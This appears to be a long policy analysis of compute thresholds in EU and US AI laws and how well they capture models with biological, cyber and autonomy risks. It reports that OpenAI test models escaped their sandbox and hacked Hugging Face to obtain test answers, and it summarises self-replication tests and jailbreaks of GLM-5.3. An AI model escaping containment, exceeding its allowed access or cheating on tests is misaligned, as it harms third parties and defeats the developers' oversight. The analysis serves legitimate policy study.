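The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

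The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is about one person for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, which is already out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, or three to nine for each current staff member. The unit would also need time to look for dangerous models below the line.

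Much of the pressure to raise the threshold comes from numbers like these. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the number, but it had not committed to a change. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic was asking for a lower threshold of 10^25, the same as the EU's.

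Raising the line would reduce the workload but make more misses likely. If the AI Office can't closely examine every model above 10^25 operations, it could still require notification and basic tests for all of them and save its own evaluations for the most capable. This would fit compute's role as a first filter better than a higher line would.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the presumption at 10^25 operations unchanged. The new law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed many rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit assessment, until December 2027 or later. It kept the systemic-risk duties on their original timetable, as the National Law Review notes. In the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, the amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56. The articles between them contain the presumption, the notification rule and the Commission's power to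 designate models. Article 51 already lets the Commission change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

The amendments do strengthen the AI Office in other ways. They require the EU to give it adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure. They also clarify its authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under this authority, the AI Office can enter business premises, examine records and order a company to explain how its system works. The authority does not depend on training compute, so it also covers systems whose models were trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

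## The American line at 10^26 operations

The American threshold is ten times higher than the European one. It comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological data.

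No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations at the time, so in effect the order exempted every existing model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that. The order also required reports on any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, and at 40% utilisation it would take about a month.

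The order told the Department of Commerce to set lasting criteria, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the department had finished. By then California's legislature had used the same number in SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, with the same compute threshold.

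*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks the veto of SB 1047 was a mistake. That bill would have imposed stricter duties, but it also would not have covered a capable model below 10^26 operations.

### What the state laws count

SB 53's definition of training compute, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, which must review it every year, covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. If a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a "frontier model". The definition doesn't mention the computation used to write synthetic data or to train a teacher model.

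A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. The second condition matters for companies that modify other people's models. If a company downloads the model in the example and adds 10^24 operations of its own, the modified model's total is above the line, but the company has supplied less than 1% of it. On a plain reading, that company is not a frontier developer.

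A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A laboratory with little revenue of its own can therefore still meet the test if a large technology company owns it. Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act that selected developers using the 10^26 figure together with a training cost of about $100 million. That version also covered some smaller models distilled from a frontier model if they cost at least $5 million. An operation count would easily miss such models. New York later adopted a $500 million revenue test like California's, and its law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

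Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also applies to large frontier developers and will require annual independent audits from 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, groups the three laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right way to start, since the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Under laws of this kind, a false alarm means little more than paperwork for a developer.

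### Duties that follow the model

Nearly all of SB 53's duties concern individual frontier models, even though the law assigns them to developers.

| Training compute and revenue | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Over 10^26 operations, revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a full transparency report, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents |
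| Over 10^26 operations, lower revenue | Publish a shorter transparency report and report critical safety incidents |
| 10^26 operations or fewer, any revenue | None for that model |

A large frontier developer's safety framework, for example, must cover its frontier models, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Each violation can cost the developer up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

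Of the law's duties, whistleblower protection comes closest to covering a whole company, because it applies to a frontier developer's employees. But it mainly protects warnings about catastrophic risk, and the law's definition of that risk again refers to frontier models.

A large frontier developer can therefore have no obligations for some of its best models. If it trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and an equally capable one with 9 × 10^25, it must publish a transparency report only for the first. Leading developers often publish reports for models like the second anyway, but then the public is relying on the kind of voluntary commitment that the law was supposed to replace.

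### What Anthropic disclosed

Until December 2026, outsiders could only guess how often this happened, and they disagreed about whether any model was above the line. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2025 that outside analysts put a few models there, while Brookings wrote that no current model qualified and that the line was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Brookings is wrong about the size of the gap, because training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had already used more than a third of the threshold's 10^26 operations. Brookings also counted five to eight companies under the law's jurisdiction, but if no model had passed the line, the law would cover only companies that had started training a model that would pass it.

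McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is the best evidence so far that the American line misses frontier models. He said some took far fewer, and outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. backslashN quotes a similar passage from an article Kaplan published the same day. But in IT之家's account, McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not explain how Anthropic counted operations.

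The figure includes post-training, but the counting method could still matter. Vladimir Nesov suggests in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic may have made some of its Opus models by continuing to train earlier ones, or by distilling its larger Mythos model. SB 53 counts the original training run toward a modified model's total. If Anthropic counted only the new operations, its total for a model could be below 10^26 while the total under SB 53 was above it. The disclosure doesn't show whether Anthropic did this.

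The disclosure also uses the word "most", which allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, probably took more than 10^26 operations to train, and that Opus 5.5 perhaps did too. He puts Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below the line.

Nesov had previously estimated 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 models. That figure fits a network that uses 650 billion parameters per token and trains on 120 tokens for each of them:

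6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26.

After the disclosure, he suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25.

Nesov chose the new figure to fit McCandlish's statement, so it is not independent evidence for that statement. The revision shows how loosely public information constrains these estimates. Both estimates seemed plausible to an experienced analyst, yet they differ by a factor of four and fall on opposite sides of the American line.

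Anthropic could both lose and gain from this disclosure. McCandlish says that publishing the information puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, and that a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains more efficiently. That would make the statement more credible, since it invites regulation of Anthropic's own models. But a reputation for efficiency also helps attract customers and investors, and the disclosure supports a bill that Anthropic wants Congress to pass. McCandlish also admits that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures, so its claim to be more efficient is partly a guess.

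### The Hugging Face attack

McCandlish gave an example of what the 10^26 line had missed. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

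The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of this triggered SB 53, and neither did similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later. McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He could have meant the compute threshold or the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

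The definition of a critical safety incident seems at least as likely to be the obstacle. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently hurt nobody. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the attack met neither test, OpenAI would have had no duty to report it even if the models had taken 10^27 operations to train, and lowering the line to 10^25 would not have changed that.

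The attack is therefore weak evidence about where to set the threshold for operations. It is better evidence that a law needs to cover models before release, when they have no customers and outsiders may not know they exist. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

### Sacks's 10^27

Sacks began campaigning against the 10^25 line in October, when a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, he added that the proposed line was about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, EconoTimes reports.

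Sacks and McCandlish could both be right. Sacks was talking about leading models at any company, and McCandlish about most of the models from one. If a developer released seven models at 8 × 10^25 operations and an eighth at 10^27, most of its models would be below the American line and its largest would be at Sacks's figure.

They may also rely on different kinds of evidence. Sacks spoke four days before Anthropic's disclosure, and his figure matches the outside estimates for Mythos, which are based on chip capacity. Such estimates depend on the number format, especially for NVIDIA's Rubin chips. By Nesov's figures, these chips perform 4.4 times as many operations per hour with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an analyst who wrongly assumes 8-bit training would overestimate the operations more than fourfold. Under the state laws, an operation counts the same at any precision.

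Nesov offers another way to reconcile the two. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that a larger model, which Anthropic has put off training until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, 10^27 is too high for the best released models but about right for the next generation.

To settle the matter, developers would have to publish the number of operations used in each stage of each model's training, the number format, and any earlier model they started from. SB 53 does not require transparency reports to include training compute. Cloud companies could check the figures, but SB 53 and RAISE impose duties only on developers, while SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

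Even perfect figures wouldn't be enough to determine where the line should be. Sacks compares the proposed line with the largest training runs, but a regulator who wants to avoid missing dangerous models needs to know the smallest run that can produce one. If McCandlish is right, some frontier models took fewer than 10^26 operations, so the fact that others took 10^27 doesn't justify leaving the line where it is.

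Sacks's point about cost is better. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, which at $2 an hour costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that. If computing keeps getting cheaper at its recent pace, the price will fall to $1.4 million in seven years, so a fixed line at 10^25 would apply to smaller and smaller companies, as Sacks predicts.

A revenue test would prevent most of that. Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers, and under a rule like California's, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would avoid the heaviest duties however much compute it used. Sacks's objection is strong only if the federal bill gives small companies costly duties or defines large developers too broadly. Sacks, a venture capitalist, has an interest in start-ups that might have to comply, and Anthropic has an interest in rules it can afford more easily than they can.

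### Revenue, spending and tested capability

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds by whether they depend on the developer, the resources used to make the model, the model's abilities or its effects after release. They generally advise against thresholds based only on the developer. They prefer training compute as the measure of resources, though they think it works best with other measures.

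Revenue is easy for outsiders to check, since companies report it and auditors examine it, but it is almost unrelated to what a model can do. A $500 million revenue test alone would cover every large supermarket chain, so regulators can use it only to narrow a group they have selected by some other measure. It also misses a new laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but no products. Because California uses the previous year's figure, a company with fast-growing sales can train and release a powerful model before it counts as large.

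A spending test avoids some of these problems. Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill with no compute test, which covers any developer that spent at least $100 million on AI in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The annual test would include a laboratory with no revenue, and it could count experiments and synthetic data that an operation count leaves out. Some efficient models would also meet the $5 million test. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training cost about $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour, although it took only a thirtieth of the American compute threshold. The bill would cover DeepSeek only if the company also met the annual test.

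But a fixed spending line, like a fixed electricity line, becomes outdated faster than a fixed compute line. If better methods cut the required compute threefold a year and chip prices keep falling, the cost of a given capability drops about 73-fold in three years. Spending is also easier to manipulate than an operation count. A company that owns its chips has to decide how much of their price to count toward each model's cost. A discount from a cloud provider also lowers the cost without changing the model.

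Tested capability is closest to what regulators care about, and testing could identify Anthropic's efficient models however few operations training them took. A rule could cover any model that scores within a year's progress of the best. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 174, so the line would now be at 160, and GPT-5 would fall below it. The line would rise automatically as the best models improved, but like a rising compute line, it would stop covering models that were still as dangerous as before.

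A public index would also have missed the models that attacked Hugging Face, because outsiders can't test a model that a company hasn't shared. Only the developer's own tests could have caught them early. Such tests can affect a company's behaviour before release. OpenAI said that a later model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI chose that threshold and ran the tests itself, so a law that relied on such tests would need someone else to check the results.

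Combining the measures would work better than choosing one. LawAI, a legal research organisation, told California's expert group that compute is an excellent initial filter and that capability evaluations are a promising addition. It also suggested exemptions and different levels of duty, so that the rules don't depend on a single number.

The simplest way to close the gap that McCandlish revealed may be to use compute to decide which developers have duties, but not which of their models those duties cover. Once a company had trained one model above the line, its duties would extend to all its models of similar or greater ability, including those it uses only internally. If Nesov is right about Fable, this rule would cover Anthropic's Opus models without anyone having to establish whether a particular one took 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26. The rule would still miss a developer such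 as DeepSeek if all its models were below the line, so the state would also need the power to add developers based on test results, as the European Commission can.

### California's review

California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, and new ones every year after that. The law requires the "frontier model" definition to apply to models at the frontier, and McCandlish's statement suggests that the definition no longer does so reliably.

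The law also requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These considerations favour compute, because a capability test does badly on all three. The list doesn't specifically require the department to estimate how many dangerous models a definition would miss. The department stopped accepting public comments on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

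*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of California's main decisions in carrying out SB 53. One author now works at Anthropic and one adviser at OpenAI. The report describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that later laws can use. On that view, if the law misses an efficient frontier model, the state loses more than a transparency report, because it also learns less about what models of that size can do.

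In November 2026, Newsom's administration proposed going much further than changing the compute line. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Standards for every company would make the compute line less important, though the state would still need some way to decide which models to examine most closely.

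Congress could also change California's threshold indirectly. SB 53 requires the department to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the state law's purpose. If Anthropic's bill passed with a threshold of 10^25 operations, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same number.

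## How well compute sorts models with dangerous capabilities

The capability scores discussed so far mostly measure mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Governments worry more about biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control, and evaluators test for these separately. A high score on such a test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an ability becomes dangerous when it makes a real obstacle to causing harm easier to overcome. The same model could therefore be dangerous in a well-equipped laboratory and of little use to a novice.

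### Testing biology, cyber skills and autonomy

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models since late 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test of biology knowledge with more than 280 open-ended questions, on which people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%.

A more demanding test measures how much a model helps people without scientific training plan laboratory work. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean that 54% of the AI group did.

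Carrying out a protocol is much harder than writing one. CSIS cites a trial in which 153 people did the laboratory work themselves, and access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed all the stages. AISI, however, reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who consulted the model more did better, but this may be because the most determined participants both consulted it more and worked harder.

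Cyber tests are more realistic because both the attack and its target are software. AISI gives models short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The best models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks in 2025, compared with under 9% in late 2023. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026.

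By December, AISI needed a harder range, which *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a network with stronger defences and no planted way in. The two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All three ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what they can do, which may be more than the public can get them to do.

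OpenAI rates Astra's cyber abilities as "Critical", the higher of the two danger levels in its safety framework. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. OODA Loop quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra is the first model it has placed at this level. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings may be correct if OpenAI's standard for "hardened" is lower than Irregular's for "fully hardened".

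Tests of autonomy measure how much a model can do alone. In AISI's tests, the best models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as buying time on a cloud service, the best success rate rose from under 5% to over 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

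### Twelve models and three lines

The next table compares such findings with three compute thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI use similar wording for their lower biology threshold, which concerns serious help to people with little expertise. The biology findings come from the developers' own assessments, as summarised in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which is also the source of the results for The Last Ones. The findings on Chinese models come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The compute figures come from Epoch AI.

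| Model | Training compute | Finding | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5 to 6.4 × 10^25 | Biology: below the threshold | 10^23, 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Unknown; an older list put it over 10^26 | Biology: at the threshold, as a precaution | Perhaps all three |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Biology: at the threshold, as a precaution | 10^23, 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Unknown | Biology: same level as Opus 4 | 10^23; others unknown |
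| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown | Biology: same level; The Last Ones: 0 of 10 runs | 10^23; others unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | Biology: same level; The Last Ones: 6 of 10 runs | 10^23; others unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | Unknown | Biology and cyber: High; The Last Ones: 2 of 10 runs | 10^23; others unknown |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Unknown | Cyber: similar to Opus 4.5 on short tasks | 10^23; others unknown |
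| GLM-5.2 | Unknown | Cyber: similar to Opus 4.6 on short tasks | 10^23; others unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | Cyber: High | 10^23; others unknown |
| GLM-5.3 | Unknown | Cyber: builds complete exploits by itself | 10^23; others unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Cyber: Critical | 10^23; others unknown |

All 12 models almost certainly crossed 10^23, since Llama 2 70B did so in 2023. That line therefore can't separate these models at all.

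Only three of the models have even a rough compute figure. If a model counts as dangerous when its developer placed it at the biology threshold, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 are dangerous and GPT-4o is not. The compute lines at 10^23 and 10^25 flag all three models, so they miss neither dangerous one but raise a false alarm for GPT-4o. The line at 10^26 flags only Opus 4, so it raises no false alarms but misses GPT-5. This assumes the older figure for Opus 4 is right.

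All of these counts could be wrong. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and if the true figure were just over 1.5 times as high, GPT-5 would be above 10^26 and would no longer count as a miss. The danger labels are uncertain too. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could give novices this kind of help, and Anthropic also acted as a precaution. If GPT-5 is harmless, the 10^26 line correctly excluded it.

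Three models are also far too few to establish an error rate. A compute threshold that missed three-quarters of all dangerous models would catch two in a row about 6% of the time. A regulator would need about 29 dangerous models with known compute, all above the threshold, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one dangerous model in ten.

If Vladimir Nesov's outside estimates are right, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 took fewer than 10^26 operations, which would raise the number of misses at the American line from one to three. McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models also suggests more misses at that line. There isn't enough evidence to say whether misses are common at the European line.

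### A larger but less direct count

Using general ability as the measure gives a larger sample. Among the models in the table that developers placed at the biology threshold, Claude Opus 4 has the lowest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 143.4. Epoch AI gives both a score and a compute estimate for 36 models, counting updated versions separately. If every model scoring at least 143.4 deserves scrutiny, eight of the 36 qualify.

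| Line | High-scoring models caught | High-scoring models missed | Lower-scoring models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 28 of 28 |
| 10^25 | 3 of 8 | 5 | 10 of 28 |
| 10^26 | 1 of 8 | 7 | 2 of 28 |

These results are poor, but they probably exaggerate how often the lines miss capable models. The five misses at 10^25 are all Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish enough information for Epoch AI to estimate their compute at 4.2 to 5.8 × 10^24 operations. More than 20 closed models that score above Opus 4 have no estimate, and many of them may have used enough compute to cross the European line. The false alarms include GPT-4 and other models that were near the frontier when they came out.

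A high index score may also overstate how dangerous the five models are, since AISI suggests that developers behind the frontier may train more heavily for mainstream benchmarks. Even so, the count shows that a model can match Opus 4's general score with about half the compute of the European threshold.

### Why a strong correlation can still sort badly

In the same data, some models outscore others that used far more compute. DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.9 with 3.5 × 10^24 operations, while GPT-4.5 scores 137.7 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^26, over a hundred times as many. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is now about six times what it was in mid-2025. The scores' margins of error overlap, but a hundredfold advantage in compute should have produced a clear lead.

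Such reversals are most common between models with similar compute, even if compute predicts ability well overall. Suppose that the correlation between ability and the logarithm of compute is *r* across all models. Among models near a threshold, compute varies much less, but data quality, training methods and post-training vary as much as ever. If *k* is the spread of log compute near the line divided by its spread across all models, the correlation among the nearby models is

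r × k / √(r²k² + 1 − r²).

In an invented case, *r* is 0.9, and compute typically varies by a factor of 100 across all models but only by a factor of two near the line. Then *k* is 0.15 and the correlation near the line is 0.30. If the differences in capability that compute doesn't explain follow a bell curve, a model trained with 10,000 times as much compute as another is more capable 99.8% of the time, but one trained with twice as much is more capable only 59% of the time, little better than chance.

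AISI found a similar pattern when it plotted a risky ability, political persuasion, directly against pre-training compute. Larger models changed people's views more, even among open models that AISI had post-trained in the same way. But post-training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger, and some small models trained this way rivalled much larger ones.

### Biological models and the 10^23 line

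President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The European Union uses the same figure for a different purpose, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

A lower compute threshold for biological models makes sense because specialised models learn from narrower data. Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb is that biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, which would make 10^24 operations the equivalent of 10^26. The executive order set its biology threshold ten times lower, at 10^23. By the usual formula, a model with 7 billion parameters would cross that threshold after training on about 2.4 trillion DNA letters, if each letter counts as a token, and one with 40 billion parameters would cross it after about 420 billion.

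Such models can also design new sequences. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used genome models to generate thousands of candidate designs for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The work needed specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis, extensive laboratory screening and experts throughout. CSIS concludes that the study is weak evidence that a novice could soon make a weapon, though such models might help a laboratory that already has the skills and equipment.

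Anterola and colleagues explain why expertise still matters by dividing a biological attack into stages and multiplying the chance of success at each one, given success at the earlier stages. If AI doubled the chance of success in planning from 50% to 100% but the remaining stages had a combined 1% chance, the overall chance would rise from 0.5% to 1%. Chatbots mostly help with information, while biological models help with design. Physical and practical barriers limit both kinds of help, although Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation is already weakening them.

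Nobody yet knows how many dangerous biological models a compute threshold of 10^23 operations would miss, because there is no agreed way to tell which models are dangerous. The usual question-and-answer tests don't suit a model that produces DNA sequences, and there are no standard AI tests for the later stages of an attack.

Training data may be a better guide to dangerous capabilities than compute. AISI reports early evidence, though not from genome models, that leaving harmful material out of training can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. The executive order's test already depended partly on the type of data. If leaving out sequences from human viruses also works for genome models, a future rule could depend more specifically on which organisms the sequences came from.

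### Harmful campaigns and ordinary work

Puri (2026) argues in *Small models, big threats* that if governments lowered the general compute threshold far enough to stop many kinds of online harm, they would also disrupt much legitimate work.

Puri, a researcher at RAND, took past cases of disinformation, email fraud and other online harm and broke each into the text, images and audio that an AI system would have to generate. Puri measured how much computing each piece needed on an older NVIDIA chip, then ran repeated simulations that varied details such as model size and message length. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and consumer-grade hardware could generate the content for nearly all the campaigns.

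The study then measured some common academic and business tasks, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls, detecting spam and training product recommendation systems. Each took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit strict enough to block the campaigns would also block these tasks.

This comparison concerns the compute used to carry out a task, so it applies most directly to export controls and other limits on access to chips. Lowering a training threshold would not restrict a spam filter that runs on an existing model, but it would cause a similar problem for developers. Puri cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Training a model of that size on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 operations. A threshold low enough to cover that model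 would also cover all 36 models in the count above, down to Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns. The harms in the study are also mostly different from those the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds are meant to address. Fraud and disinformation do serious damage, but police, banks and online platforms can act against them without knowing how a model was trained. The study is strong evidence against using one compute threshold for every kind of harm, but weaker evidence against a high threshold meant only for the most capable models.

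### How quickly open-weight models catch up

A compute threshold may catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss later models that match it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag seems to be a little longer for cyber skills.

AISI measured the gap in cyber skills between open and closed models in two ways. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. In AISI's tests of 2025 models, the gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests, and a model may stall because it can't sustain a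 long plan, even if it has the cyber skills for the next step.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but found it well behind the best closed American models. Soon after, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether another Chinese model, Kimi K3, could turn known flaws into working exploits. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, which averaged 76.2% on the benchmark.

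Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap again. Fasano and colleagues found in September that it could build complete exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model to do so at a sophisticated level. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 slightly further back, which would make it a little weaker than Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in emphasising the danger of freely available rivals, but the government tests of the earlier GLM-5.2 also support a gap of only months.

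These models may well be below the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates training compute of 4.4 × 10^24 operations for GLM-4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and has no figure for GLM-5. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 with twice as much compute as GLM-4.7 and still stayed below the threshold.

A training count also doesn't measure how well a model's safeguards work. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of attempts with simple techniques, and none of the same attacks worked on Claude models with safeguards. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests when the company tested attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even good safeguards would give little protection on an open-weight model, because users can remove them cheaply and the developer can't recall the copies.

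The delay still has some value. If a threshold leads to early testing of the first dangerous model, software companies have several months to fix flaws before a comparable model is available to everyone. Mythos Preview helped selected defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during its restricted release, according to Fasano and colleagues.

### Thresholds based on tests

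A capability threshold applies to a model based on what it can do in tests, regardless of how many operations its training took. The large developers already set such thresholds for themselves, but define them differently. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the expected harm. Anthropic's February 2026 framework had no cyber threshold.

Anterola and colleagues try to derive common minimums from these rules. For cyberattacks they start from expected harm:

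expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

They calculate this for each kind of attack with and without AI, then add up the differences. They adjust the total for how the developer releases the model, since open weights expose more people to harm than access for a few approved customers.

The researchers estimate that unrestricted public access to the most advanced models would add about $68 billion a year to cyber losses, which they put at $500 billion without AI. They compare this increase with a reference level of $1 billion. The estimate ignores any help AI gives defenders, and most of the inputs are the researchers' own judgements. They trust only the broad conclusion that the added losses would exceed the reference level, which holds even if losses without AI are $100 billion.

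Their proposed cyber threshold would require stronger safeguards for any model that completed The Last Ones even once with a budget of 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both qualify, and Opus 4.6 would not. OpenAI's own framework did require extra safeguards for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's framework contained no cyber rule that Mythos Preview could trigger, but Anthropic restricted the model's release anyway.

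A model that completes the range 10% of the time would fail all ten runs of such a test about 35% of the time. A score of 0 out of 10 is therefore weak evidence that a model can't complete the range, and a regulator who wanted more certainty would have to pay for more runs.

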